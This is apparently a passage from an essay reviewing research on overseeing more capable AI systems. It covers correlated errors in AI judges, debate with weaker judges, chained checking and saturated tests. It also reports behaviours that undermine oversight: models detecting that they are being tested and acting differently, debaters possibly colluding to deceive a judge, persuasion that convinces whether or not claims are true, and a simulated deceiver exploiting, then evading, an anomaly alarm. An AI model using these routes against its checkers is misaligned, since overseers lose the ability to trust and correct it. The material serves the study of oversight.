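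A fair comparison of two models' mistakes must allow for agreement by chance. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 94%, that is 12 points above chance, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 12 ÷ 18, or about 0.67. Goel and colleagues used a refined version of this measure, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

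They then asked nine AI judges to mark 39 models' written answers to thousands of difficult questions without seeing the solutions. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this is legitimate, since better models also resemble good judges more, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

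A chess program can overrate players who share its blind spots, and an AI judge can overrate models for the same reason. Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve the problem if it was built in a similar way to the model being judged.

A panel of judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement will make the verdict look more reliable than it is. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. They don't know why, and the models all date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed. If it continues, adding more AI judges will help less as the models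 improve.

A mind that is strange in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense is harder for people to understand, but it should also have different blind spots from a human judge's, so the judge might catch some of its mistakes. This depends on how much of AI models' view of the world comes from human writing.

### Debates in front of a weaker judge

A judge can also get help from a debate between two strong systems. The theorems about debate assume perfect debaters, and in 2024 two teams tested how well real models do.

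*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which judges answered questions about stories they could not read. Two copies of a strong model read the story and each argued for a different answer, and the judges had to decide from the debate alone. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The judges also became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive.

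*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It compares debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and with letting the judge answer alone. Judges did consistently better with debate than with consultancy. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

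This second result matters more for judging a superior mind. Khan's judges lacked access to a story they could have understood, so a debater could help them by quoting the right sentence. But a horse can't understand debt, so showing it the contract wouldn't help. The experiments are strong evidence that debate can supply missing information, but much weaker evidence that it can make up for missing ability.

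They also tested models that had never been trained to debate with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory predicts accurate verdicts only after such training.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the result changes with the ability of each side. They used the chess rating formula to give every model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. They then compared these with the model's general rating, which was based on people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

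On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. This makes sense because the same model argued both sides, so any gain in skill helped the honest debater as much as the dishonest one. The results were roughly the same on two other sets of questions. On a fourth, ability made little difference to either judging or misleading.

The overall estimate is much less encouraging. Engels and colleagues calculated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with a gap of 400 points in general rating, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. As the gap grows, the estimate falls towards 50%, the success rate of a judge who tossed a coin.

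In these debates, how well a judge did depended on its own ability, and the AI judges 400 points below their debaters were poor models. People would not necessarily do as badly across the same gap. A person could be far below a superhuman debater and still be a competent judge, but nobody has tested this with a debater that is superhuman in general. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other.

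### Checking in small steps

A person who can't check a much more capable system might still be able to check a slightly more capable one, use that system to check a better one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried something similar on chess puzzles, with two intermediate models between the weakest and the strongest. This recovered more of the performance gap than a single step did, especially for the largest student models, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in predicting which replies people prefer.

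Engels and colleagues worked out when more steps should help. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose that the final system is 800 points above the first checker, and that the task favours the checker enough to give it an even chance against a system 400 points stronger. The rating formula then gives these results:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
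|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Each smaller step is safer, but more steps are needed, and any of them can fail. In this example the best chain has four steps and still fails two times out of three. If the task doesn't favour the checker at all, a single step is best, and it succeeds only about 1% of the time. The plan therefore depends on finding tasks that are much easier to check than to cheat at.

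The calculation also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If neighbouring models share their mistakes, as Goel and colleagues fear, then when the first checker misses an error, the other checkers may all miss it too.

### When the tests run out

All these experiments depend on measuring how capable each model is, which is getting harder for the best models. Engels and colleagues explain why any test works only over a limited range of ability. Below some level everyone fails, as toddlers do at chess, and above some higher level more ability makes no difference, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. A test is *saturated* when the strongest systems have reached that upper level.

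A test can quickly become too easy to distinguish between the strongest AI systems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI systems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% by September 2026, though the later score is on a corrected version of the set. A score that high shows that a system is very good at such problems, but it leaves little room to measure how much better a stronger system is.

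METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure meant to stay useful for longer. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. But METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks give unreliable estimates above 16 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had by then reached at least that level. Longer tasks would extend the range, but somebody has to design them, find out how long they take people, and decide what counts as success.

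People can still rank systems that are too capable for a test to measure by having them compete against each other, as chess engines do, although the ranking applies only to that contest.

Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model then behaves differently, its results may be a poor guide to what it will do in ordinary use. Test designers can unknowingly reveal that a task is a test, just as Clever Hans's questioners gave him the answers.

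### When being convinced is poor evidence

A judge who can't check an answer directly may go by how convincing the explanation is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

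The AI system's advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information very fast. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments with similar results. In one large set of them, the number of facts in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the listener.

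Persuasion isn't always misleading, since someone who changes his mind after hearing many relevant facts may be right to do so. But a judge needs the system to persuade him more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose that half of a system's claims are true. If it convinces him of 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, then 75% of the claims he accepts are true, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If it convinces him of 95% of both, only half of the claims he accepts are true, the same proportion as among all the system's claims.

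So a system that gets better at persuasion can make a judge's verdict worthless even if its claims stay just as accurate. The judge can't easily notice this, since he feels equally convinced whether or not his verdict is reliable. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest limiting how much a system may write, and how fast, as a modest precaution. Another precaution is to have an equally persuasive system argue the other side, as in Khan's debates, where more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

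### A mind that gains from being misjudged

The students in the training experiments had no reason to mislead anyone, and the debaters argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them. A more capable mind might have its own reasons to mislead a weaker judge, and could then deliberately behave as that judge expects.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated this with a bargaining game in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. In each of twelve rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything.

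The receiver believes the sender is one of two simple types. A *threshold* sender starts with an offer near zero and improves it after each refusal, up to a fixed limit. A *random* sender makes every offer at random. The best reply to a threshold sender is to refuse low offers until they stop improving. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the best reply is to accept any offer.

A sender that can work out how the receiver reasons will take advantage of this:

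1. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make.
2. The receiver concludes that the offers are random.
3. The sender then makes low offers, and the receiver accepts them all.

The receiver updates its beliefs correctly at each stage, but it can't consider the true explanation. A long run of low offers doesn't change its mind, because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce that sequence as any other.

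Alon and colleagues' remedy is for the receiver to also check whether *any* of its explanations fits what has happened. Three of the eleven possible offers are 0.2 or less, so a random sender would make eleven such offers in a row only about once in 1.6 million games. The receiver can also check how much money it has received. A random sender should hand over about six units in twelve rounds, give or take one, so a receiver who ends up with two has good reason to be suspicious.

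In the simulations, the receiver checks both the pattern of offers and its total income. If these match neither type of sender, it refuses all further offers, at a cost to both sides. A sender that foresees this must make more varied and more generous offers to keep up the pretence. With one choice of settings, this reduced the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's by more than 40%.

The receiver notices that something is happening that it can't explain, which gives it some protection, but it never finds out what the sender is doing. Unlike Wolpert's dog, it learns that it is missing something, but only by recording what it expected and comparing that with what it got.

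The method has serious drawbacks. A strict receiver often mistakes a genuinely random sender for a deceiver and loses money it could have had, while a lenient one lets deceivers take more. The best settings also differed between senders. Behaviour that doesn't fit the receiver's expectations doesn't prove that the other mind is more capable, because that mind might be simpler than expected, unusually generous or just making mistakes. Alon and colleagues suggest that an overactive alarm of this sort might help to explain paranoia in people.

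A more capable deceiver can also predict exactly when the alarm will go off and stay just below that point, so the receiver still loses something, but less than before. The alarm helps only if the threat to stop dealing is real, as it is for a player who can refuse an offer. A company or government that had come to depend on the system it was checking would find that threat much harder to carry out.

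The method is weakest against a mind that behaves as expected until the last moment. Alon and colleagues mention the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, who feeds the children well because she means to eat them. In the bargaining game, a sender could act like a random one for eleven rounds and offer nothing in the twelfth, and no test of its record would reveal this in time. The receiver would lose very little, because each round is worth at most one unit. When the receiver could lose everything in one decision, a perfect fit with past behaviour gives much less protection.
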